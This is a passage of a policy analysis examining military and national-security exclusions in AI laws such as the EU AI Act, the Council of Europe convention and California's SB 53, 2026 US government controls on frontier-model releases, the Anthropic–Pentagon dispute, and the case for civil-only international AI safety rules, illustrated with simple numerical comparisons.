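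Critics have focused on the national-security exemption. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the official commentary, it applies regardless of the type of entity involved. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, who said that the convention's principles and obligations were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raise serious questions about their legal certainty and enforceability. The wording supports her criticism, because "related to" is much looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". A government that gave one model to both its tax office and its intelligence service could try to exempt the whole project from the convention. Members of the Council of Europe would still be subject to the European Court of Human Rights, whose convention has no general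 exclusion for national security. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed the AI convention but are not subject to that court.

The convention does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from members. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the Act's military exclusion would apply there too.

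### Other national and state laws

Defence carve-outs are common elsewhere, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers economies that matter to AI policy but host no frontier developer, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and the EU. It reports that carve-outs like the AI Act's "recur across the sample". The dataset excludes defence and national-security instruments because governments often don't publish them and any count would be incomplete.

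Their other findings suggest that these exclusions currently exempt armed forces from few binding rules. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. A defence exclusion matters more when the rules are strict, so governments that write one into a weak law now may be settling the scope of a stronger law later.

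The laws differ in what places defence work outside them:

| Law | What decides | A model with civilian and military customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Purpose of the supply or use | Covered, apart from the military's own use |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Purpose, within limits that a presidential decree sets | Covered, since it does not serve defence alone |
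| Canada's proposed AI and Data Act (lapsed in 2025) | Whether the defence minister or an intelligence chief directs or controls the activity | Covered, apart from work under their control |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No general exclusion, but conflicting federal contracts take priority | Covered, unless a contract conflicts |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Whether the public can use the service | Covered as a public service only |

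Canada's test is the easiest of these to apply, because an organization chart shows who controls a project. It would also have excluded everything those officials controlled, including uses unrelated to security.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The large developers among them must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The law has no military exclusion, but it accommodates federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

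The provision on contracts is the most unusual, since it lets the Pentagon and a developer agree on an exemption without telling California. A contract that forbade a company to disclose test results could override the duty to publish them. The word "strictly" limits this to cases where the company can't obey both the contract and the law, so its other duties would continue. New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian law closely and has no general exclusion for defence work either. Neither state could regulate a model that a federal agency trained for itself, because American states have no power over the federal government's own operations.

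China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which leaves out a military laboratory without mentioning the military. A separate data-security law leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A rule based on public access is far easier for outsiders to check than one based on purpose, but it also excludes a company's most powerful model while only its own staff use it.

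### A model sold to the public and to a defence ministry

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, and a European defence ministry subscribes. The AI Act distinguishes a "model" (here, the trained network) from a "system" (here, the chatbot). The Act covers the chatbot because it has civilian customers, but does not cover the ministry's use of it for defence.

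The duties on the underlying model also still apply. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only "AI systems", while two research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters mentioned models when they meant to exclude them. Even if a court read the military exclusion as covering models, it would not apply here because this model would not be serving defence exclusively. The company must therefore document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

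The exclusion could still weaken these duties when it comes to incident reporting. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI "system". If the model fails during a military operation, the company could argue that the system involved was outside the Act and that it had nothing to report. The company might not learn of the failure at all, since a ministry has little reason to tell a supplier how an operation went wrong. Yet the version the public uses could have the same fault. The company would be wise to investigate and fix it, but the Act does not require the ministry to warn anyone.

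### The same model, fine-tuned on classified data

The ministry now wants a version trained further on its secret archives. The original model remains on the market, so the company's duties for it don't change. It is harder to say whether anyone owes those duties for the new version.

Under guidelines on general-purpose models that the Commission issued in July 2025, the answer depends partly on who does the training. If the original developer does it, the work counts as part of the same model's life, and the developer's duties continue. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be:

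3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations

Fine-tuning on an archive would normally need a tiny fraction of that, so a defence contractor, or the ministry using its own computers, could make the classified version without taking on any model duties.

If the original developer does the work and sells the result to the ministry, a literal reading of Article 2(3) keeps the new version in scope, because the sale is a commercial supply and the clause does not exclude models. But it would be odd for the Act to regulate the model inside a military system and not the system itself. Article 2(3) also begins by protecting the member states' powers over national security, and the EU's treaties let a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A court would probably not make a company show regulators test results based on military secrets, so the duties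 on the classified version would formally apply but have little practical effect.

Tests on the public version of a model are a poor substitute for tests on the military version, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and a military customer may want some of them removed. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If another company agreed to such changes, a regulator who had examined only the public model would not learn about them.

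### A model built inside an intelligence agency

An agency that trains its own model and uses it only for intelligence is outside the Act on almost any reading. The duties on general-purpose models begin when somebody places a model on the market, and the agency never sells its model. The analysts' software built on the model counts as an AI system, but the Act excludes it because it is used only for intelligence.

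The AI Act does not exempt a system merely because it is secret or used in-house. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the Act applies to a public authority that builds a system for its own staff to predict fraud in household allowances. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act's research exclusions hardly support leaving a company's in-house model entirely outside the Act. A frontier developer that used an unreleased model to run parts of its business might therefore have duties that an intelligence agency with an identical model would not.

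The Act could apply to the agency again if it also used the model for something other than national security, such as ranking job applicants, since recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. The agency would reply that choosing spies is a national-security task, but that argument is weaker for support staff such as cooks. In practice, a regulator is unlikely to find out, because the Act does not require the agency to tell anyone that the model exists. The only checks on it are therefore national ones, such as parliamentary committees and the courts.

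### A defence-funded system moved to border control

In the last case, a company develops a surveillance system with money from the European Defence Fund, and a border force later adopts it to detect people crossing illegally. The funding source doesn't affect whether the Act applies. The Act didn't cover the system while it served only the armed forces, but it does once the border force starts using it. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act covers Frontex, the EU's border agency.

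A national border force might still call its work national security. Poland and Lithuania, for example, have described the migrants whom Belarus has sent to their borders since 2021 as a "hybrid attack". Under the Court's definition, that argument could cover a system that monitors the border for armed intruders, but it would be implausible for one that helps officials assess asylum claims.

If the Act applies, the border force has to make sure a finished military product meets civilian requirements. It may need to know how the developers collected the training data, some of which may be classified. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how it was made. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI already has to meet procurement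 and certification standards. Those standards may make a system reliable, but they were not written to protect asylum seekers from a false match.

The Act may not help the border force get the missing documents. When somebody turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must normally hand over technical information and assist with testing. A defence company could argue that it has no such duty because the Act did not apply to it when it supplied the system. A supplier can also avoid the duty by stating clearly at the outset that nobody may convert its product to a high-risk use. A careful border force would therefore require the documents in its purchase contract.

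Besliu found that no EU institution tracks what happens to systems funded by the European Defence Fund once the projects end. She describes two projects, worth €18 million and €13.5 million, whose participants include firms that also develop dual-use technology. One of the firms, HENSOLDT, says nobody has used its military sensors or mission computers for civilian purposes. Systems like these could move to civilian use, but few may have done so yet.

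Companies have a reason to design for the Act from the start, because they can sell a compliant product to both military and civilian customers. Vogiatzoglou thinks this will make purely military versions unprofitable for many suppliers. A border force that takes over a system from its own country's army faces no such commercial pressure. Outsiders will also struggle to check what it does, because the Act places high-risk border-control systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

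## The case for civil-only AI safety rules, premise by premise

The AI Act excludes AI used for military purposes, and a single court can settle disputes about that exclusion. An international regime would have to draw a similar line, but its member states would share no such court. The most detailed proposal for such a regime, by Trager and colleagues (2023), covers only civilian AI, and events in 2026 have tested most of their reasons for that limit.

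### How the International AI Organization would work

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would set minimum safety standards, which each country's regulator would apply to its developers. The IAIO would then check the regulators, much as ICAO does in aviation. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialized chips AI developers need.

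The IAIO might require a country to write these bans into its own law before certifying it. Punishing a violator usually requires governments to act together, and each would rather leave it to the others. With the bans already in law, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. A small group of countries could start the regime and admit others later.

The main rival idea in 2023 was an "IAEA for AI" with authority over both civilian and military uses. Trager and colleagues preferred to have national regulators deal with developers, so that countries with leading companies would have less reason to fear that inspections would spread their technology.

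Their proposal counts every model as civilian unless somebody built it "under the direct authority of the state" for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive work. This carve-out depends on who builds a model as well as why. But they also write that the distinction between civilian and military AI depends on the "application context", and the two tests often disagree:

| Model | By who built it | By where somebody uses it |
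|---|---|---|
| A company's public chatbot | Civilian | Civilian |
| The same model on a defence ministry's computers | Civilian | Military |
| A version that a company trains under a ministry's direction | Probably military | Military |
| An intelligence agency's own model, later released to the public | Military | Civilian |

The formal definition, which classifies a model by who built it, excludes much less. A commercial model stays under the rules even when an army uses it.

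### The five premises

Trager and colleagues give three principal reasons for regulating civilian AI first. They also predict where serious risks will appear and how civil rules will affect armed forces. Together these make five premises:

1. Private companies build most frontier models.
2. Serious risks will appear first in civilian AI.
3. Arms control is slow and often fails.
4. States will accept common rules for civilian AI.
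5. Civil standards will spread to military AI.

They conclude that governments should not hold up civil rules until they can agree on military ones, but should work on both in parallel. They do not think military AI is safe, because in their view armed forces can compete more fiercely than companies, and states that are behind have the strongest reasons to cut corners. They recall that scientists went ahead with the first nuclear test despite believing there was a small risk of igniting the atmosphere.

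Evidence that military AI is dangerous therefore does little to weaken the argument for civil-only rules. A stronger objection would be that civil rules cannot work without military ones, or that exempting the military weakens the civil rules.

### A private frontier under growing state control

In 2023, there was strong evidence that private companies led frontier AI development, though Trager and colleagues qualified the claim with "at least for now". In 2022, industry produced the overwhelming majority of leading models, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the federal government.

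Companies still build the leading models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that such models turned a White House that had promised to free AI from regulation into a would-be gatekeeper. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then heard from Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these conversations had gone on in secret since the summer. If any government agency were ahead of the companies, it would probably be the NSA in codebreaking, yet the companies' progress alarmed it.

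The US government did not build these models, but during 2026 it gained a good deal of control over their release:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order on access to frontier models before release |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both |
| 26 June | The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
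| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finished the framework for access before release, but did not publish it |
| Early December | The press reported that the NSA had asked developers to pause research on cryptography |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the government helps choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not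 authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

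The legal basis for this was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's confidential letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. It is also unclear whether a company "exports" a model by answering a foreigner's questions online, since the user never receives the model. Under a rule about foreign military intelligence, everyone, including Americans, lost access to a civilian product for more than two weeks.

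Two weeks after that order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. He seems right, because a company that has just seen the government force a rival's best product off the market will not treat the next request as optional.

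Under the IAIO's formal definition, all these models are still civilian because no government directed their construction, so the premise that the frontier is private still holds. But that premise supported the case for civil-only rules partly because private development seemed to put frontier models within reach of ordinary civil regulators, and they are less within reach now than in 2023. In the United States, an intelligence agency now decides which models count as frontier models, using a test that foreign regulators cannot see.

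The work on cryptography is closer to the edge of the definition. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt it and to confine any later research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei says that it is unclear whether all the companies complied and that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If the agency chose such a team's problems and reviewed its results, the government could plausibly claim that the team worked under its direct authority. A civil-only regime would then not cover any model the team built, even though company employees had built it on company computers.

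### Where serious risks appear first

As Trager and colleagues expected, the capabilities that most alarmed the US government in 2026 came from companies. They are also right about the reach of commercial models. A commercial model is available online in many countries at once, so a single flaw can do harm in all of them.

The public record covers civilian AI better than military AI, though. Companies announce what their models can do, and some laws now require them to report serious incidents, but nobody has to publish the failures of a classified system. The public learned of Hanford's deliberate release of radioactive iodine 37 years after it happened, and an accident with a military model might stay secret just as long. The lack of well-known military AI accidents is therefore weak evidence that civilian AI is more dangerous than military AI.

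A risk that appears first in a company's laboratory may not stay civilian for long. Intelligence agencies want the most worrying abilities of the 2026 models, finding security flaws and perhaps breaking codes. The executive order offers the government access before other trusted partners, and Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. The stated purpose is testing, and the order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model, but an agency may still have a new capability weeks before the public does. A civil-only regime would cover the developer's safety tests and the public release, but probably not the agency's use of the model.

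So the premise is a fairly good guide to where dangerous capabilities originate, but a much weaker guide to who will first use them to do harm. Who uses them first matters for estimating how much of the total risk civil rules would cover.

### Slow arms control and slow civil rules

Arms control has usually been slow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. Nobody has found a quick way to limit a weapon that several rivals already want, least of all when compliance is hard to check.

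However, governments can sometimes agree quickly on treaties that cover military activity. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents covers submarine reactors, yet governments wrote it in five months, partly because it only requires states to report certain accidents. It does not limit what navies may build or provide for inspections. Trager and colleagues' premise is well supported for rules that would restrict military capabilities, but less so for rules that would only require a warning.

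The premise is comparative, so the speed of civil rule-making also matters. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence, but two years after it opened for signature it had only one of the five ratifications it needs. Trager and colleagues hoped that states could agree on the structure of their proposed regime within six months of a global summit, but three years after they wrote this, no such organization exists.

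Even a civil treaty on frontier models may face some of the difficulties of arms control. An airline can show foreign inspectors its maintenance records without helping an enemy, but a test of how well a commercial model finds security flaws is also a test of a potential weapon. The US government has classified its own tests of this kind. A rival that received the results would learn what American agencies might be able to do, and a government asked to share them would react much as it does to a request for an arms inspection.

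The IAIO's design reduces this problem by leaving the details with national regulators. The organization could then ask whether a regulator tests for certain dangers and acts on the results, without seeing the results themselves. That would make agreement easier, but the organization would have to rely on what each government says about the models that matter most.

### Will states accept common civil rules?

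Governments now accept more civil regulation of AI than they did in 2023. The EU can now enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and South Korea and California have AI laws in force. Even the US administration, which campaigned against AI regulation, has set up a process for testing models before release.

Companies also have reasons to support common rules. Trager and colleagues expected them to dislike the cost of adapting products to each country, and to fear that one firm's accident would cause a backlash against them all. Anthropic's conduct after the June order fits this prediction. It offered the government early access, prompt reports of serious safeguard failures, and staff to help with testing. It also called for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, and hoped the new arrangements might become a template for international coordination.

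But a government can regulate its own companies without accepting a common standard or any outside check on how it applies one. The American arrangements would do badly in an audit like ICAO's, because Congress has not explicitly authorized them and the framework is still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a European regulator could not test an American model before its release and would have to trust a process it knew almost nothing about.

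The purpose of the American controls is another obstacle. Bove (2026) reports that when the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure its "alignment" with US interests. Other countries could adopt a safety standard, but they could hardly adopt one based on American interests. The June order also treated citizens of allied countries the same as citizens of rivals. The IAIO would reward a country that has a good regulator with open trade, but under the June order having one made no difference.

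Trade pressure may also be weaker than in aviation, where access to the American market gives ICAO's standards much of their force. American companies make the AI models that other countries most want to buy. If the United States stayed outside the IAIO, members would have to give up those models to put pressure on it, and each would be tempted to make exceptions. The proposed limits on chip exports would not help much, since American companies design most of the chips.

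This evidence covers one administration over a few months, so it doesn't prove that the United States would refuse to join. Conner wants Congress to write clear rules for frontier models and subject any restriction on a model to disclosure and judicial review. Such a law could be the basis for an international standard. For now, the premise that states will accept civil rules is well supported for domestic rules but has very little support for rules that involve outside certification.

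### Do civil standards spread to the military?

Trager and colleagues expect civil rules to affect military AI in three ways. Armed forces rely on civil technology and suppliers, so safer civil products should make military ones safer. People may also hold military AI to the civil standard even where it has no legal force. And monitoring methods that regulators develop for companies could later help monitor military systems. The European military airworthiness rules are a good precedent, because defence ministries copied them from civil rules, largely to save money and trouble.

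Deborah Cheverton expects a similar influence but treats much of it as a risk to defence. In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, she argues that military exemptions do not fully shield defence from civil rules because the technology is dual-use. Civil rules can change which products companies offer, make it more expensive or risky to develop AI for defence, and influence how courts judge military uses. Similarly, under REACH, armed forces with a valid exemption could still lose access to a chemical because its civil market had disappeared.

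Cheverton wants defence officials to take part in debates about civil rules. If she is right that civil standards spread into military practice, states may accept those standards less readily, because a defence ministry that expects civil rules to constrain it has a reason to weaken them or demand a wider exemption.

**The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.** Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

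In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

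The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because it punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions. Anthropic said it disagreed and might seek further review.

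The dispute weakens the idea that a civil supplier's standards will still apply when the armed forces use its products. A customer as large as the Pentagon can find another supplier. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

However, this is a less direct test than it appears. Anthropic's prohibitions were contract terms about what the military could do with its models, whereas Trager and colleagues were mainly concerned with safety and reliability. A military that insists on choosing its own targets would still want a model that doesn't make targets up. A contract term is also easier to escape than a law, because the Pentagon can look for a supplier that doesn't impose it. If every supplier had to meet the same civil standard, the Pentagon could not avoid the standard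 by switching suppliers, though it could pay a company to build a separate version.

The majority's reasoning could still discourage defence ministries from adopting civil safety measures. Many of these measures make a model refuse certain requests, and a ministry could see those refusals as the same kind of supply risk. Ministries are more likely to copy a test that catches errors than a safeguard that lets the supplier's judgement override their own.

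**Influence in the other direction.** In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) fear that low military standards will spread to civilian life. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They begin with nuclear power and Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found formal risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society's decision-makers should choose how much risk to accept.

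Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers and some AI safety organizations have set their own standards instead. They say these groups use the idea of an arms race with China to justify putting general-purpose models into defence systems that would fail established engineering tests. Military and civil safety standards serve as precedents for each other, so lower thresholds in defence could spread to critical civilian systems. Their best evidence that rivalry need not lower safety standards is that Starr worked during an arms race.

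Their case rests largely on history and on how AI developers have redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". They show how military standards could plausibly weaken civil ones, but they don't identify a civil threshold that has fallen as a result. Their doubts about AI's usefulness in defence are also less convincing now that an intelligence agency wants companies to stop research because it might work too well. The concern about thresholds doesn't depend on those doubts, since a capable model can still be unreliable.

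The events of 2026 only partly fit Khlaaf and West's argument. The government that wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use also restricted public access to the company's models because they seemed too dangerous. Security arguments made the rules stricter about who could use a model and looser about what the armed forces could do with it. Khlaaf and West foresaw the loosening, which a civil-only regime would do little to stop. Members of such a regime would have to watch for military exceptions spreading into civil standards.

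### A numerical comparison

A simple model shows how the premises combine. Suppose that a regime's benefit is the product of three fractions:

risk reduction = participation × share of risk covered × effectiveness

Participation is the fraction of states that join. The share covered is the fraction of all AI risk in those states to which the rules apply, and effectiveness is the fraction of this covered risk that the rules remove. The values here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 90% of states would join a civil-only regime covering 80% of the risk, and that 40% would join a full regime covering all of it. Each regime removes half the risk it covers:

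Civil-only: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Full: 0.4 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.20

The civil-only regime reduces risk much more, even though it covers only four-fifths of it, because more than twice as many states join. The full regime would match that only if 72% of states joined, or if it removed 90% of the risk it covers.

The advantage depends on how much risk remains civilian. Call the covered share *s*. The two regimes are equally good when:

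0.9 × *s* × 0.5 = 0.20, so *s* ≈ 0.44

If civil rules cover less than about 44% of the risk, the full regime is better. This threshold is the same at any level of effectiveness, as long as both regimes are equally effective.

Relabelling civilian work as military lowers the covered share. If states relabel a fraction *r* of the risk that the civil rules originally covered, the share falls to 0.8 × (1 − *r*):

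| Civil risk relabelled as military | Share still covered | Civil-only regime | Full regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 44% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

A few decisions could reverse the order, because few developers build the most capable models. Suppose five equally risky models account for all the civil risk, each contributing 0.16. The civil-only regime still scores 0.22 after governments relabel two of them, but it drops to 0.14 and falls behind after they relabel a third.

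How likely a government is to take a project out of the regime depends on how the rules distinguish civilian from military AI. If the distinction rests on use, a government could exempt a project by giving it a military application, unless the rule required an exclusively military purpose, as the AI Act does. Under the IAIO's formal definition, the government would have to take charge of building the model, which is a much bigger step. A company that wanted to keep selling the model abroad would resist this, but a government that already directs its leading companies could do it more easily.

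The American government gained control over releases in 2026 without relabelling anything. Secrecy of this kind leaves the covered share unchanged but makes the rules less effective, because other states cannot check whether a regulator applies them. If it halved the civil-only regime's effectiveness to 0.25, the score would be:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18

This is below the full regime's 0.20, but only if the full regime's effectiveness stays at 0.5. Secrecy would probably harm the full regime more, because that regime would require checks on classified military projects as well as commercial ones.

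### What the model leaves out

The model counts every state equally, although most have no frontier developer. If participation instead measured the share of world AI risk in the member states, losing one leading country could matter more than gaining a hundred others. If half of all risk came from one country that refused to join even a civil-only regime, participation would be at most 0.5 and the regime would score at most 0.20. That country would presumably refuse to join a full regime too, so both scores would fall, but their ranking would not necessarily change.

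It also assumes that civil rules have no effect on military AI. If they removed a tenth of the risk in the excluded fifth, the civil-only regime's score would rise slightly:

0.9 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.38

If low military standards instead reduced the effectiveness of the civil rules from 0.5 to 0.4, as Khlaaf and West might expect, the score would fall to 0.29. Neither effect changes which regime scores higher. The full regime would do better only if the civil rules' effectiveness fell below about 0.28, so with these numbers participation matters far more than influence in either direction.

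However, the military carve-out could reduce the participation that is supposed to justify it. A country might refuse to limit its civilian developers if it thought a rival would continue the same work in a military laboratory. This is most likely among the leading military powers, whose membership matters most.

Time is missing too. Trager and colleagues regard civil rules as a first step, so a fairer comparison might be between starting with civil rules and waiting for complete ones. If a civil-only regime could begin in three years and a full one in ten, the totals after fifteen years would be:

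Civil-only: 12 years × 0.36 = 4.32

Full: 5 years × 0.20 = 1.00

The case for adopting civil-only rules early is even stronger if states can later extend them to military systems, but a military exemption can also become permanent. The Chicago Convention has excluded state aircraft since 1944, and its members have repeatedly declined even to clarify the exclusion. When states extended the convention on protecting nuclear material to domestic facilities, they still excluded military material.

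## Ways to bring military AI under common safety rules

Governments that start with civil-only rules could add limits on their armed forces later, and those limits would not have to include inspections. Five designs have precedents in other fields, and each asks more of a defence ministry than the one above it:

| Design | Closest precedent | What a defence ministry has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
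| Residual duty not to endanger others | Due regard for civil aircraft | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |
| Military standards equivalent to civil ones | European military airworthiness rules | The standards, and perhaps who enforces them |
| Exemptions with a time limit and public notice | Halon deadlines | That an exempt activity exists, and until when |
| Full coverage with a right to withdraw | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Whatever the rules require, until the state leaves |
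| Full coverage with inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Enough to satisfy foreign inspectors at its own sites |

### Designs that leave defence ministries in charge

A residual duty on military AI might require armed forces to stop a hacking agent from spreading beyond its target, or to warn a supplier when they find a fault in a model that civilians also use. The best argument for this design is that states could agree on it quickly, since ministries would disclose nothing in normal times and so would have little to negotiate about.

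The main objection is that outsiders often can't see a breach or prove who was responsible. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. Within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and it caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility. A residual duty would have made the attack unlawful, but the victims would still have had nobody to enforce it.

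A defence ministry could instead write its own AI standards and promise that they are equivalent to the civil ones, as European air forces do for airworthiness. The ministry would keep its secrets, and a company with civilian and military customers could do much of the safety work once for both. Part of such a system already exists in the United States, where a 2023 directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

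It is harder to judge whether military and civilian standards are equivalent for AI than for aircraft. A bolt needs much the same strength in an airliner and a military transport, but a defence ministry may not want a model that refuses requests. Parallel standards would therefore work better for reliability, theft protection and failure reporting than for which requests a model refuses.

The third design in the table applies the civil rules to the military but lets a ministry exempt an activity for a fixed period if it notifies other governments. As with halons, a deadline gives engineers a reason to look for ways to comply. The notice could concern computing power, which is easier to count than copies of a model. Suppose a ministry declares that it is taking 50,000 chips out of civil oversight, that each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity:

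50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day

The ministry could then reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, in about 58 days. Other governments could estimate the largest model it could have trained, but would not know what it had trained. The ministry would object that a rival could learn the size of its programme from the notice. Renewals can also become routine, and an exemption that lasts a year may still apply after the model it was meant for is no longer in use.

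### Full coverage with a right to withdraw

A government is more likely to put its armed forces under common rules if it can withdraw from them when its security is at stake. The NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly the same clause.

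Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a treaty capping the computing power used to train a model include a clause letting members withdraw on four months' notice. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined but that some country outside the treaty could still catch up. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it ended.

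Finke's treaty would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because of how states have used such clauses.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed the decision, and withdrew again in 2003, citing American hostility. Many members still do not recognize the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. In both cases the departing state decided for itself which events were extraordinary enough to justify leaving, so the withdrawal clause has the same weakness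 as a self-judging exception in trade law.

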